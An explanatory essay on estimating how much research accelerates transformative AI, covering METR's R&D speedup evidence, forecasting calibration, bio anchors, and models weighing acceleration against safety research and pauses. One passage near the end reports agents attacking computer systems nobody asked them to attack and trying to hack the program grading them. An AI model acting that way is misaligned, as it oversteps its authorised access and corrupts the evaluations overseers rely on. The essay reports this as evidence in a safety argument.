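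Its main evidence was an index that combines many benchmarks. Since October 2025, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The figure fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers, perhaps because the index had scored Anthropic's earlier models too low or other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. It was much more confident that faster growth in training computation wasn't the explanation (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). But new methods can also speed up progress. Epoch AI found that its index began rising 90% faster in April 2024, roughly when companies turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning, and few people would credit that jump to automated research. That jump can't explain METR's result, because nearly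 all of METR's baseline period came after it. But new methods may have sped up progress again in late 2025, and METR thought causes other than AI had probably influenced the acceleration then.

If METR's central guesses are right, AI alone has raised Anthropic's pace to about 1.8×. Greenblatt's central estimate for around this date was 1.1×, which was probably far too low, partly because the models improved faster than he expected. He had taken a score of 16 hours on METR's tests to mean that an AI could do eight-hour tasks at a company. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude Mythos Preview, released in April 2026, reached at least 16 hours. Anthropic had stronger models by October, so METR's result doesn't show whether AIs limited to eight-hour tasks could have doubled the pace.

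Anthropic had been more cautious in public, saying in August that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that in the private version of the same document, Anthropic gave a central estimate just under 2 and considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

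Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concluded that events were several months ahead of AI 2027. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.) He added that a naive extrapolation puts full self-improvement less than a year away, and METR saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration. On Greenblatt's assumption that research drives 55% of progress, an overall pace of 1.8× corresponds to a progress multiplier of about 2.5, half the multiplier for a superhuman coder in AI 2027. But much of METR's evidence concerned tasks with clear answers, and Greenblatt had found AIs far weaker at work that needs judgement. The extrapolation assumes that AIs will improve equally fast at both kinds of work.

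A general acceleration also reduces the time that most other contributions save. If the whole field moves twice as fast, a rival who was 60 days behind may need only 30 to catch up. The researcher with the program-synthesis method should then halve her estimate of a day and a half, unless her method also helps AI do research.

### Lines of code and work led by AI

Companies more often publish figures that are easier to collect, such as how much code AI writes. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that its engineers were producing eight times as much code. According to Tokenfeed, the company admitted that this almost certainly overstated the real gain. In a survey, 130 employees put the gain at four times, and Anthropic thought the real figure was somewhat lower. Redwood Research had earlier guessed that engineers might be less than twice as productive even when AI wrote 90% of their code, because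 AI makes it easy to produce code of little value.

Staff surveys have problems too. In a METR trial in 2025, experienced programmers believed AI had made them 20% faster when it had slowed them down by 19%. METR (May 2026) criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample, coarse questions and framing, and thought it provided little evidence about risk.

Even a correct productivity figure has to be converted into an estimate of overall progress. Anthropic estimated in April that doubling progress would take roughly ten times the productivity gain it was seeing, or people working about 40 times as fast. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Greenblatt said about five times as fast would be enough, and thought the AI Futures Project's model implied around eight. His 2025 formula gives a figure close to his own. If research drives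 65% of progress, staff working 4.7 times as fast would double it, and staff working 40 times as fast would make it more than six times as fast. A company that believes it needs the 40-fold speedup could therefore notice much too late that its progress had doubled.

Anthropic's estimate that Claude led 26% of its research and development work in August is more informative than a count of lines, but neither measures speed. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic drew up a list of about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July. Claude investigated how people and AI did each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude graded AI's part on a scale from no involvement to full autonomy. Claude collaborated in or led more than 90% of the work.

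Suppose the 26% used to take 26% of the staff's time, and Claude now does all of it instantly. The remaining 74% would still take as long as before, so the staff would finish 1/0.74, or 1.35, times as fast. If Claude also halved the time for everything else, they would finish 2.7 times as fast. But if the 26% consisted of tasks that nobody would have bothered to do without AI, the gain might be close to zero. A reader of Redwood Research's blog dismissed the share of work done by AI as a measure because having AI changes what work a company does.

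The trend can also be misleading. Claude's share was below 1% in February. A task moves from "collaborates" to "leads" when a person goes from doing part of it to supervising, which may save a lot of time or very little. If many tasks were just short of that threshold in February, a modest improvement could have moved them all to "leads".

### What a 1% improvement costs

METR tried a more direct measure in July 2026, using a public contest called the NanoGPT speedrun. Contestants try to train a small language model to a set standard as quickly as possible, and by March they had cut the time to under 86 seconds. Two prolific contestants' answers implied that each further 1% reduction takes about 16 hours of work, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour.

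METR then gave the same problem to AI agents and calculated an "expenditure horizon" for each, the budget above which a person gets more improvement than the agent for the same money. The horizons ranged from zero to about $3,000. The apparent improvements from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 were only random variation in the timings. The newer GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made real improvements, though METR thought only about 70% of the best models' changes were good enough for the contest to accept.

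So the best of these agents were cheaper than people for roughly the first 1% of improvement, and more expensive after that. METR concluded that agents working alone weren't having a dramatic effect on this kind of research. Its later finding about Anthropic is consistent with this, because people there direct the agents and choose the ideas, and the models were newer.

By the earlier conversion from efficiency to time, a lasting 1% gain that nobody else would have found is worth a day and a half. But $2,500 spent on the speedrun probably buys much less, because most of its tricks won't help a huge model and other contestants would soon find them anyway. One exception is Muon, a method from the speedrun for adjusting a model's settings during training, which has since spread widely.

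## Turning a judgement into a number

The speedrun contestants could say how much a 1% improvement was worth because a clock timed every attempt. Researchers who wonder whether their own work brings transformative AI closer have no such measurement. They usually start from a feeling, such as "this could matter a bit", and have to turn it into a credence that other people can use or dispute.

### What entitles anyone to a number

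In *Bayesian Mindset*, Karnofsky thinks a probability means something if the person giving it is calibrated, so that about 30% of the things she calls 30% likely happen. He doesn't think it has to be based on data about how often such events happen, though many people do. He says most people start out badly overconfident and improve quickly with practice. One of his examples is Scott Alexander, whose yearly predictions about world events and his own life have been well calibrated, apparently without much quantitative data.

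Calibration requires outcomes, and that's a problem here. The program-synthesis researcher can find out whether her method works. But nobody will ever observe the date on which transformative AI would have arrived without her, so nobody can score her 60-day lead. The best she can do is to score a substitute, such as her credence that another group will publish a comparable result within three months. (Even that is imperfect if she publishes first, since rivals who read her paper may drop their own.)

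A researcher can also test her predictions about her own experiments. If she predicted success with 80% confidence 40 times and 24 of the experiments succeeded, she was right 60% of the time and should lower such estimates. This record is less useful for judging a 5% estimate that will take years to resolve. Even for the best forecasters, most of the evidence of accuracy comes from questions that resolve within about a year.

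### Bets, quartiles and second opinions

Karnofsky estimates his credence in a claim by imagining a ticket that pays $100 if the claim is true, then asking himself the most he would pay for it and the least he would sell it for. He was sure he wouldn't pay $80 for a ticket on fully self-driving cars being on sale by 2030, or sell one for $20. That put his credence between 20% and 80%, and he thought 50% was a reasonable starting point before doing any research.

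Comparison with known odds works better for small probabilities, where such a wide range is no use. The researcher asks herself whether she would rather win $1,000 if her method works or if she draws the one red ball from a bag of 20. If she prefers the bag, her credence is below 5%, and she can try a bag of 50, and so on until she has no preference. The comparison doesn't work for transformative AI itself, because money might be worth far more or far less to her in a world that has it.

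A single figure also doesn't show how uncertain someone is, so some forecasters give quartiles. In *My AI Opinions*, Alexander defines AGI as AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. He gives it a 25% chance of arriving by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. The first two dates are seven years apart and the last two are 11 years apart. The scenario he finds most likely has AGI in 2031, three years before his median.

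The researcher can do the same with her lead. Suppose she thinks it is equally likely to be under 10 days, 10 to 30 days, 30 to 80 days, or over 80 days. If typical values in the four ranges are 5, 20, 50 and 165 days, the average is 60. More than two-thirds of that average comes from the top range, in which nobody else would have had the idea for months. The expected date shift depends on the average, so if she used her median of 30 days, she would mistakenly halve the shift.

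She can also split a claim into steps. She might give a 20% chance that her search works on large problems, a 50% chance that, if it does, it needs little enough compute to be practical, and a 50% chance that, if both are true, it beats existing methods at something important. Multiplying these gives her 5% for the whole claim.

Finally, she can ask other people, preferably before they talk to each other. Say three colleagues privately put the chance that her method is on the route at 5%, 20% and 60%. If the head of the laboratory had announced his 5% first, the others might have come down to 10% and 15% without learning anything. They can then discuss why their answers differ. Perhaps the colleague who said 60% counts any system that uses a little program search. The Delphi method, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s, formalises this process. People answer anonymously,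 read a summary of the group's answers and reasons, and then answer again.

### What surveys show about wording

In autumn 2023, Grace, Stewart and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2024). They asked when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and the combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047. They also asked when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply, and that forecast reached 50% only in 2116. Since occupations consist of tasks, the two dates should be close together.

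Grace and colleagues don't know what causes the gap, which also appeared in 2016 and 2022. Before answering the question about all occupations, respondents had to consider truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and name a job that would be among the last to become automatable. This may have made them think of obstacles. Only the question about tasks included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Some respondents may also have thought about when employers would adopt the machines, although both questions included an instruction not to.

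A smaller change, asking for a probability instead of a year, also had a large effect. Half the respondents named the year by which they would give a milestone a 10%, 50% or 90% chance (AI Impacts calls this the fixed-probabilities version). The others gave the probability that it would happen within a set number of years. For machines that can do every task, the 50% point was 17 years away in the first version and 34 in the second. Asking one colleague for a year and another for a probability can therefore make them appear to disagree when they think the same thing. It's safer to ask everyone both questions.

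Estimates of small probabilities may be especially sensitive to how the question is asked. Grace and colleagues cite a study by Karger and others in which changing the question changed college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI by nearly six orders of magnitude. The estimates were much lower when the question included the odds of some other unlikely events.

According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), the 2023 survey was still the latest large one in early 2026, while prediction markets and models based on computing power pointed to the 2030s. The Forecasting Research Institute surveys a smaller panel, LEAP, every month. In its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance that most panel members would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the experts' median date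 for it is 2050, with quartiles of 2039 and 2065.

The 2050 figure is easy to misread because it leaves out the 20% chance that the event never happens this century. Including that chance lowers the probability by 2050 to 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%, and the overall forecast doesn't reach 50% until the late 2050s. The institute's own post *Introducing LEAP* originally said the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030, but the institute had asked what share of panel members would choose that scenario as the closest match. A person certain of moderate progress could still expect 23% of the panel to call it rapid. The institute corrected its report after a reader pointed this out.

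Surveys rarely ask about particular research directions. Grace and colleagues came closest when they asked how much slower AI progress would have been over the past decade with half as much of each of five inputs. Respondents thought a smaller fall in computing costs would have mattered most, and less researcher effort or progress in algorithms would have mattered least. However, suspiciously many answered 0% or 100%, so some had probably misunderstood the question. LEAP's survey on AI research and development focused on benchmarks, hiring, company valuations and data centres. The AAAI question about scaling up current approaches is about as specific as the big surveys get, so anyone who wants expert opinion on a direction such as program synthesis will have to collect it themselves.

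Experts' past forecasts are another reason for caution. The 2023 respondents expected AI to need 27 years to solve long-standing mathematical problems such as the Millennium Prize problems. Williams reported that Alpöge and Claude proved one of these, the Riemann hypothesis, three years later, though with Alpöge guiding the work. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that in late 2025 the median expert expected the best score on a hard programming benchmark to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had scored 33% by the time the institute published the forecasts, though that meant solving only five of 15 problems.

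It isn't obvious whom to trust instead. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that people who expected human-level AI by 2030 had predicted AI progress in 2025 about as well as people who expected it later.

### Favourite ideas, motives and long chains

A researcher usually works on whichever idea looked best to her. If she considered 20 ideas and misjudged each a little, she probably overrated the one she chose, even if she had no bias towards any of them. A useful check is to add up the estimates of rival groups. If ten groups each give their own approach a 30% chance of being the one missing idea, the total is 300%. It can't exceed 100%, so on average their estimates are at least three times too high.

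Motives can push the estimate either way. A researcher may claim to be two years ahead of everyone else when she applies for a grant, but say that somebody would have found the same thing within a month when she wants to publish. Someone who already opposes her work has a reason to believe the two-year estimate. If she writes down her estimate before deciding what to use it for, she'll find it harder to adjust it to suit her purpose.

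Breaking a claim into steps can make it look far too unlikely. In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination, roughly the product of six stages at 50% each, and Trump won. A candidate who has survived three stages has shown that he is stronger than expected, so his chance at the fourth should go up. Likewise, if the researcher's search works on large problems, she should raise her estimates for the remaining steps. Being cautious at every step also compounds. Six steps at 80% give 26%, but if she lowers each to 60% to be safe, they give under 5%.

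Small probabilities can also be too large. Karnofsky describes "modesty probabilities", where people think something is almost impossible but still give it 1% or 10% because they don't feel entitled to a lower figure. If the researcher gives a 1% chance to a date shift of three years for this reason alone, she adds 11 days to an expected shift that would otherwise be a day and a half.

### How one parameter spoiled a forecast

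In 2020 Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy forecast transformative AI using "biological anchors". She estimated how much computation it would take to train such a system, mainly by comparing it with biological quantities such as the computation a human brain does. She then estimated how fast developers' effective compute would grow. Her forecast centred on the 2050s, which now looks about twenty years too late.

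In his retrospective, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), Alexander concludes that most of the model held up, including the strange-looking comparisons with biology. The main error was Cotra's assumption that better algorithms would make each unit of computation about 30% more valuable every year. Later data put the annual increase at about 200%, or a tripling.

A much simplified version of the model shows how much this mattered. Suppose effective compute had to grow by twelve orders of magnitude from 2020, roughly the distance Alexander describes:

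| Assumption | Growth per year | Years needed |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra's forecast | 3.6× | 22 |
| The same, with only algorithmic progress corrected | 8.3× | 13 |
| Later data for everything | 10.7× | 12 |

One parameter accounts for most of the difference. Cotra's actual model was more complicated and gave later dates, but when John Crox put newer data into an updated version, it gave a date of 2030 for AGI. The tripling is also an estimate, and researchers still disagree widely about how fast algorithms improve.

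Cotra relied mainly on one study, which found that the computation needed to match a 2012 image classifier halved every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI because researchers couldn't optimise for it directly. Even without that adjustment, the simplified model would need 18 years. But image classification was already an easy task with few big gains left, and algorithms can improve ten times as fast on harder tasks.

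She said she had spent the least time on this part and gave readers a tool for changing her assumptions. But her model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as today's typical forecast. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, thought the model was overconfident because it used single values for key quantities instead of ranges.

One of Alexander's readers had a different suspicion, that social pressure had settled Cotra's answer in advance and she would have adjusted something else if a higher rate had produced an embarrassingly early date. Alexander replied that she had only one suitable study to work from. The reader pointed out that when she later moved her forecast to about 2040, she made around five changes, none of them simply a higher rate, so there had been other things she could adjust. Neither can prove the point. Such disputes would be easier to settle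 if forecasters recorded their inputs before calculating the result, as Kokotajlo did with his 2026 estimate. Another reader warned that discounting forecasts because of their makers' suspected motives had repeatedly misled him.

The program-synthesis researcher should worry most about her estimate of the lead. If her method's chance of working could reasonably be anywhere from 2.5% to 10%, while the lead could be 5 days or 165, she'll learn more from an hour spent asking what rivals are doing than from an hour refining her 5% estimate.

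### Whether to act on the numbers

Karnofsky likes numbers partly because they separate disagreements about facts from disagreements about values. They can also expose confusion over terms, as when Christiano and Habryka found that they meant different things by AI investment. But Karnofsky calls the approach an early-stage idea with a thin track record. He also thinks it leads people to neglect judgements that are hard to put into numbers, such as "this person is very good, and I'd support her whatever she does next".

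A critic of his essay agreed with much of this but thought that people worried about AI already rely too much on probabilities. Someone who sits down at a poker table without knowing what a card is should ask how the game works before estimating the chance that her opponent has a flush. The critic thought that many arguments over AI forecasts are really about which possibilities to consider, and that exchanging numbers hides this. The critic was happy to use probabilities for questions like the risk of a war next year, where forecasters have a track record and the causes are familiar.

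People usually defend explicit numbers by saying that they have to decide anyway, and that a number lets others challenge their reasoning. The critic replied that this helps only if they have the right considerations in view. That's a serious limitation for date shifts, because the basic formula has no term for a failed approach that absorbs talented people for years. Estimating the 5% more carefully wouldn't reveal the omission. But a researcher relying on her general impression could easily miss it too, and her colleagues would have more trouble noticing. In a discussion of *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors*, one forecaster described a partial alternative, a flowchart of ways things might go with a suggested response to each.

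The philosopher Hilary Greaves has explored the more radical possibility that when the evidence doesn't favour any one probability over its neighbours, a rational person might hold the whole set rather than pick one. Karnofsky went from "between 20% and 80%" to 50%, but on this view he could have stopped at the range. If the researcher keeps ranges of 2.5–10% for her method's chance of working and 20–180 days for her average lead, and leaves the chance of being on the route at 50%, her expected date shift is anywhere from six hours to nine days. A project that is worthwhile at six hours and harmful at nine days is then neither clearly right nor clearly wrong.

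People who prefer single probabilities answer that she should weight each probability in her set and take the average. Defenders of sets say the weights would be as arbitrary as the single number she declined to choose. That's true, but she still has to decide whether to do the project, and either choice treats some parts of the range as more important than others.

Researchers who give a single probability can also say how easily new evidence would change it, which gives readers much of the information a range would. Suppose two investors each give a company's shares a 50% chance of beating the market. One knows nothing about the company, and the other has spent a week interviewing its staff. After the same encouraging conversation with an insider, the first might go up to 55% and the second only to 51%.

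### Labels and a complete estimate

Christiano called his figures for his own effect on AI progress "wild guesses". Readers can tell from this that he did little analysis and that "a few tenths of a percent" isn't a measurement, but not whether he could be wrong by a factor of two or a hundred.

Greenblatt, writing for Redwood Research, called his probabilities for the full automation of AI research "reflectively unstable", meaning that further thought could change them a lot even without new evidence. The change could go either way, because if he had expected the probabilities to rise, he should already have raised them. He also listed what had changed his mind, what evidence pointed the other way and where his earlier predictions had failed, which helps readers more than the label does.

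Alexander describes one of his estimates, of when humans could no longer stop a hostile AI, as a "hand-wavey attempt to multiply some of the others". This description is unusually useful because it shows that the figure isn't separate evidence. He also says that he mostly defers to the AI Futures Project on timelines, so anyone who averages his dates with theirs would count much of the same opinion twice.

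A complete estimate from the program-synthesis researcher might read:

> I give this method a 5% chance of writing working software more cheaply than language models by the end of 2029. A week of thought might move that to 2% or 10%. If it succeeds, I think there's a 50% chance that developers will rely on it to build the first transformative AI. My median estimate of my lead over the next group is 30 days, but the mean is about 60 because they might miss the idea for months. Multiplying the two probabilities by the mean lead gives an expected speedup of 1.5 days. I'm least sure of the lead, because I asked only two people at other laboratories and know nothing about unpublished work. I may also have made it too short because I want to publish. If someone announces a similar result this spring, I'll cut it to a few days.

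If she has room for only one line, she can write "a 2.5% chance of about 60 days, though the 60 is mostly a guess about competitors", which keeps what readers need most.

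## Weighing earlier arrival against the benefits of the work

The program-synthesis researcher expects the work to bring transformative AI forward by a day and a half. Whether that justifies dropping the project depends on how the harm from the earlier arrival compares with the good the method would do.

### The price of a day and a half

Suppose a year's delay would cut the risk of catastrophe by 2 percentage points. This figure is only an illustration, and some people would put it near zero or below, others far higher. At that rate, bringing transformative AI forward by 1.5 days adds 2 × 1.5/365, or about 0.008 points, to the risk, which is about one chance in 12,000. Across her full range for the date shift, from six hours to nine days, the added risk is 0.001 to 0.05 points.

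The work's benefits have to outweigh this added risk. She thinks the method has a 5% chance of working. If the work helps safety only in that case, a working method would have to cut the risk by 0.16 points to break even. That isn't absurd, since people can read a computer program much more easily than a neural network. If the method does nothing for safety, its other uses have to justify the added risk.

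Earlier arrival also has benefits. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues for slowing down, but he also recalls that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. About 0.75% of the world's population dies each year, so if transformative AI ended all deaths on the day it arrived, a one-year delay would lead to that many deaths. Someone who counts only people alive today should then want the delay if it cuts the risk of everyone dying by more than 0.75 percentage points. No technology would save everybody at once, so the actual threshold is lower, and people who also count future generations will accept a delay for a much smaller reduction in risk.

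A small acceleration need not grow over time, though some people worry that it will because progress compounds. In one example, a discovery attracts $2 billion of investment, which grows by 20% a year and reaches $12.4 billion after ten years. If the rest of the field's investment grows at the same rate, the discovery still puts the field ahead by the same number of days. A widely discussed graph seemed to show a "small" early gain bringing catastrophe years closer, but critics pointed out that the gain was a doubling of progress.

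### Research that needs calendar time

Safety researchers often accept some acceleration because they think their work helps safety more than it helps capabilities. This is a form of differential technological development, the strategy of holding back dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. *Notes on Differential Technological Development* (Nielsen, 2024) traces the term to a 2002 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Nate Soares thinks most people who defend their work this way are doing more harm than good.

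Soares explains why with a simplified model. In it, aligning AGI takes 1,000 person-years of research. Many people can share 900 of those and finish within a few years. The other 100 are four problems that each take 25 years of serial work, because every step depends on the one before. Researchers can work on all four at once, but nobody can finish any of them in less than 25 years.

If AGI is 26 years away, there is one year to spare. Suppose a project completes all 900 person-years of the shareable work, which is 90% of the total, but brings AGI two years closer. AGI then arrives after 24 years, when each of the four problems still needs another year. The work is only four person-years short, but it would have been finished in time without the project.

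Soares expects alignment to include such problems because he thinks it needs new concepts. He compares it to Einstein's general relativity and Alexander Grothendieck's rebuilding of algebraic geometry, which each required somebody to think for years. Sometimes a field needs a new generation, who learn the flawed concepts young enough to replace them. If alignment needs three such rounds, five years won't be enough, however many people join. The work of observing how an AI system behaves is much easier to divide among many people.

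Soares also imagines a conscientious capabilities researcher who argues that safety research will go better close to the arrival of transformative AI, when there will be dangerous systems to study and far more talent and money. Soares replies that even if this is true, it adds researcher-years, but safety research is short of calendar years.

The model has a sharp cutoff between success and failure, which makes the example more dramatic than a real decision. If AGI were 28 years away, the same project would do no harm, and if it were 20 years away, the serial work would fail with or without the project. Nobody knows how much time there is to spare. If the margin is equally likely to fall anywhere in a 50-year range, from a large shortfall to a large surplus, each year of acceleration has a one in 50 chance of turning success into failure, which gives the illustrative figure of 2 percentage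 points a year. If the range were only ten years wide, the figure would be 10 points a year, and a day and a half of acceleration would lower the chance of success by 0.04 points.

AIs that do research may weaken Soares's argument. An AI that thinks ten times as fast as a person might do 25 years of thinking in two and a half, except where it has to wait for experiments. Running more copies of the AI helps less than making it think faster. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* disputes the common assumption that doubling the number of researchers always speeds up progress by the same proportion. This supports Soares on safety research, but it also applies to capabilities research, so it would delay the arrival of the transformative AI he fears.

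Soares makes an exception for some theoretical research on the nature of minds and goals. This research might advance capabilities, but it also supplies the slow conceptual work he thinks is missing. One reader thought such judgements could justify almost anything, because most of the possible safety benefits of research haven't happened yet and people want to conclude that their own work is good. The same suspicion applies to Soares's exception, because his own institute is known for this kind of research.

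### The ratio rule

A more permissive rule is that work is worthwhile if its ratio of safety progress to capabilities progress is higher than that of research in general. The rule assumes that safety and capabilities each have an unknown threshold, and that the world is safe if safety reaches its threshold first.

Suppose the field produces 100 units of safety and 1,000 units of capabilities a year, and a project adds 2 units of safety and 10 of capabilities. The 10 units of capabilities bring transformative AI forward by a hundredth of a year, or about three and a half days. The field would have produced one unit of safety in that time, so the project yields a net gain of one unit. If it had added only half a unit of safety, it would have caused a net loss of half a unit. A project breaks even when it adds one unit of safety for every ten of capabilities, which is the field's own ratio.

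If this is right, an average piece of research is neither good nor bad, because it brings safety and danger forward by the same amount. The harm from a year's acceleration equals the value of the safety research that people would have done in that year.

The project in Soares's example passes the ratio rule. His 1,000 person-years spread over 26 years come to about 38 a year, so losing two years means losing about 77 person-years, while the project adds 900. The ratio rule and Soares's model give different results because the rule treats all safety research as interchangeable. In his model, extra work on the shareable problems can't make up for lost time on the serial ones. Someone using the ratio rule would therefore first need to ask whether her work helps with the problems that are limiting progress on safety.

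Even without serial problems, the rule needs care. Suppose a researcher's results usually help safety far more than average, but her latest one barely beats the field's ratio. By bringing transformative AI closer, that result leaves less time for her later work, which would have been better. She should compare the new result with all the research that the lost time would have allowed, including her own. Pessimists have a further reason for care, because if research as a whole is heading towards failure, the main hope may be a lucky surprise, and even average research leaves less time for one.

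Safety research also helps only if developers use it. One critic of differential development objected that researchers can't give alignment to every AI like a vaccine, because other companies and countries will keep training their own. The usual answer is that developers will adopt safe methods that cost nothing extra and make a better product. Training on human feedback met those conditions, but a method that makes AI slower or more expensive might not. A researcher who thinks developers have only a 30% chance of adopting a method should count 30% of its safety benefit.

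### What people would do with the time

Amodei, who runs Anthropic, thinks slowing AI made little sense in 2023, because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous behaviour. He compares studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks current models are far more informative, and that an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. If he's right, losing a day in 2023 mattered much less than losing a day now. Soares would presumably answer that theorists could have used the time in 2023 as well.

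AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* gives a numerical example for the "takeoff", the period between the Automated Coder and an AI that outperforms top human experts at nearly every mental task. At full speed, the takeoff lasts 18 months and carries a 75% risk that AI takes over irreversibly. Risk limits enforced by outside assessors might lower the risk of takeover to about 40% while keeping the United States ahead of China. The group estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped.

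Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, built a model on these judgements. In it, a company at full speed uses half its computing power for capabilities research, 5% for safety research and the rest for customers. The hazard is the chance per month that a catastrophe happens, given that it hasn't happened yet. If the hazards over the whole takeoff add up to *H*, the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H), so 75% corresponds to an *H* of 1.386. Safety research lowers the hazard of every later system. A pause gives it more time, but people have to live with the current system while they wait:

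**value of a month's pause = learning per month × hazard still ahead − hazard of waiting**

At the start of the takeoff, a month's pause lowers *H* by 0.086 × 1.386 − 0.002, or 0.117. This reduces *H* from 1.386 to about 1.27, and the probability of catastrophe from 75% to about 72%.

Gan, an economist, then compared several ways of using a year's delay. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, he also considered moving computing power from customers to safety research without delaying AI at all:

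| What the company does | Change in the risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Pauses for a year and moves the freed computing power to safety research | −55 points |
| Pauses for a year and uses all its computing power for customers | −12 points |
| Moves computing power from customers to safety research, with no delay | −24 points |
| Slows capabilities research so that the takeoff lasts a year longer, when safety research achieves nothing | +5 points |

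The pause that serves only customers still helps, partly because Gan assumes that a company keeps learning about safety from the models people use. In the last row, the slowdown does harm because people spend longer with dangerous systems that nobody has learned to make safer. In the third row, the date doesn't move, but the benefit is still over two-fifths of that in the first row. Someone who knows only how far a decision moves the date can't tell whether it makes catastrophe more or less likely.

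Gan chose the productivity of safety research so that a year's pause would reproduce the 40% figure, which means these results aren't independent evidence that a pause would work. He says the numbers are judgements rather than estimates. If safety research were a quarter as productive, the pause in the first row would cut the risk by only 21 points.

The AI Futures Project thinks a slowdown is most valuable late in the takeoff, when the danger is greater and smarter AIs can help with safety. Under Gan's formula, pausing early is mostly better, because knowledge gained early protects people for longer and a pause is safer while systems are weak. He finds that pausing later becomes clearly better if safety research grows three times as productive during the takeoff and half of the earlier knowledge becomes useless. In that case, the best time to start a year's pause is about nine months in,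 but this cuts the risk by only three points more than pausing at once.

In Gan's model, an extra day and a half at the start of the takeoff is worth about 0.14 points, roughly 18 times the illustrative value. The program-synthesis researcher shouldn't simply adopt Gan's value, because her method might make the takeoff start earlier without shortening it. The days lost would then be ordinary days before the takeoff, and their value would depend on what safety researchers would have done with them.

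### Speeding up the safer kind of AI

Transformative AI could come from several kinds of system, and some may be much harder to make safe than others. *When capabilities work is the safe bet*, a 2026 forum post, argues that someone worried about catastrophe can therefore sensibly work on making language models more capable. The argument depends on language models being unusually easy to align.

Suppose there's an 80% chance that the first superintelligence will be based on language models, with a 12.5% risk of catastrophe if it is and a 50% risk if it isn't. The total risk is 0.8 × 12.5% + 0.2 × 50%, or 20%. The post imagines a genius who can change any one thing by a tenth:

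| What the genius does | Change | Total risk |
|---|---|---|
| Makes language models safer | Their risk falls from 12.5% to 11.25% | 19% |
| Makes language models more capable | Their chance of coming first rises from 80% to 88% | 17% |
| Makes the other kinds of AI safer | Their risk falls from 50% to 45% | 19% |

The starting probabilities here are invented, but they give about the same gains as those in the post. The post warns readers not to take its numbers seriously and calls the assumption of an equal 10% change arbitrary. So many people already work on language models that one more person may hardly affect whether language models come first. Making the other kinds safe may be so hard that any effort is wasted.

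The table also leaves out the harm from earlier arrival. Suppose someone's work brings superintelligence based on language models forward by 1.5 days. The rival kind is equally likely to arrive at any time from four years before it to 16 years after, which gives language models their 80% chance of arriving first. The work raises that chance by 0.02 percentage points. Since the rival is 37.5 points riskier, this cuts the total risk by about 0.008 points. The earlier arrival matters only if language models come first, so if a year's delay is worth 2 points of risk, it adds back about 0.007. The two effects nearly cancel, so someone who values a year's delay at 1 point should favour the work, and someone who values it at 3 should oppose it.

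Progress in language models may also speed up rival approaches to AI, since AI coding tools help researchers explore them. Even if language models lead to superintelligence first, somebody could still build the riskier kind later unless the first superintelligence helps people prevent that.

It's also unclear how safe language models are. Amodei describes a 2026 incident in which a large group of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems nobody had asked them to attack, and tried to hack the program that graded them. This is evidence against calling language models safe, but the argument requires only that they be safer than the alternative. Nobody has built the alternative, so the comparison is almost entirely theoretical.

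### Maps and copies of the brain

Steven Byrnes, who expects brain-like AI to be hard to make safe, applied similar reasoning to neuroscience in 2023. He concluded that it would be good to speed up connectomics, the mapping of how neurons connect to each other.

Byrnes divides the brain into parts that learn, such as the cortex, and parts that mostly supply drives and instincts, especially the hypothalamus and brainstem. He wants scientists to understand the drives first, because otherwise people may discover how to build a powerful learning system before they know how to give it anything like compassion. He thinks most neuroscientists with a talent for algorithms are studying the learning parts first.

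Better maps of the brain's wiring should help more with understanding the drives than the learning method. The wiring of the cortex mostly records what one brain has learned, much as the settings of a trained neural network do, and reveals the learning method only indirectly. The hypothalamus and brainstem contain hundreds of specialised circuits, and researchers have traced few of them in detail apart from those relevant to diseases, such as the hunger circuits involved in obesity. For these circuits, the wiring is a large part of what scientists need to know.

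The history of induction heads gives some reason to doubt this division. Anthropic's researchers were also studying what trained networks had learned, yet their description helped other people design a new kind of network. A detailed map of the cortex might help in the same way.

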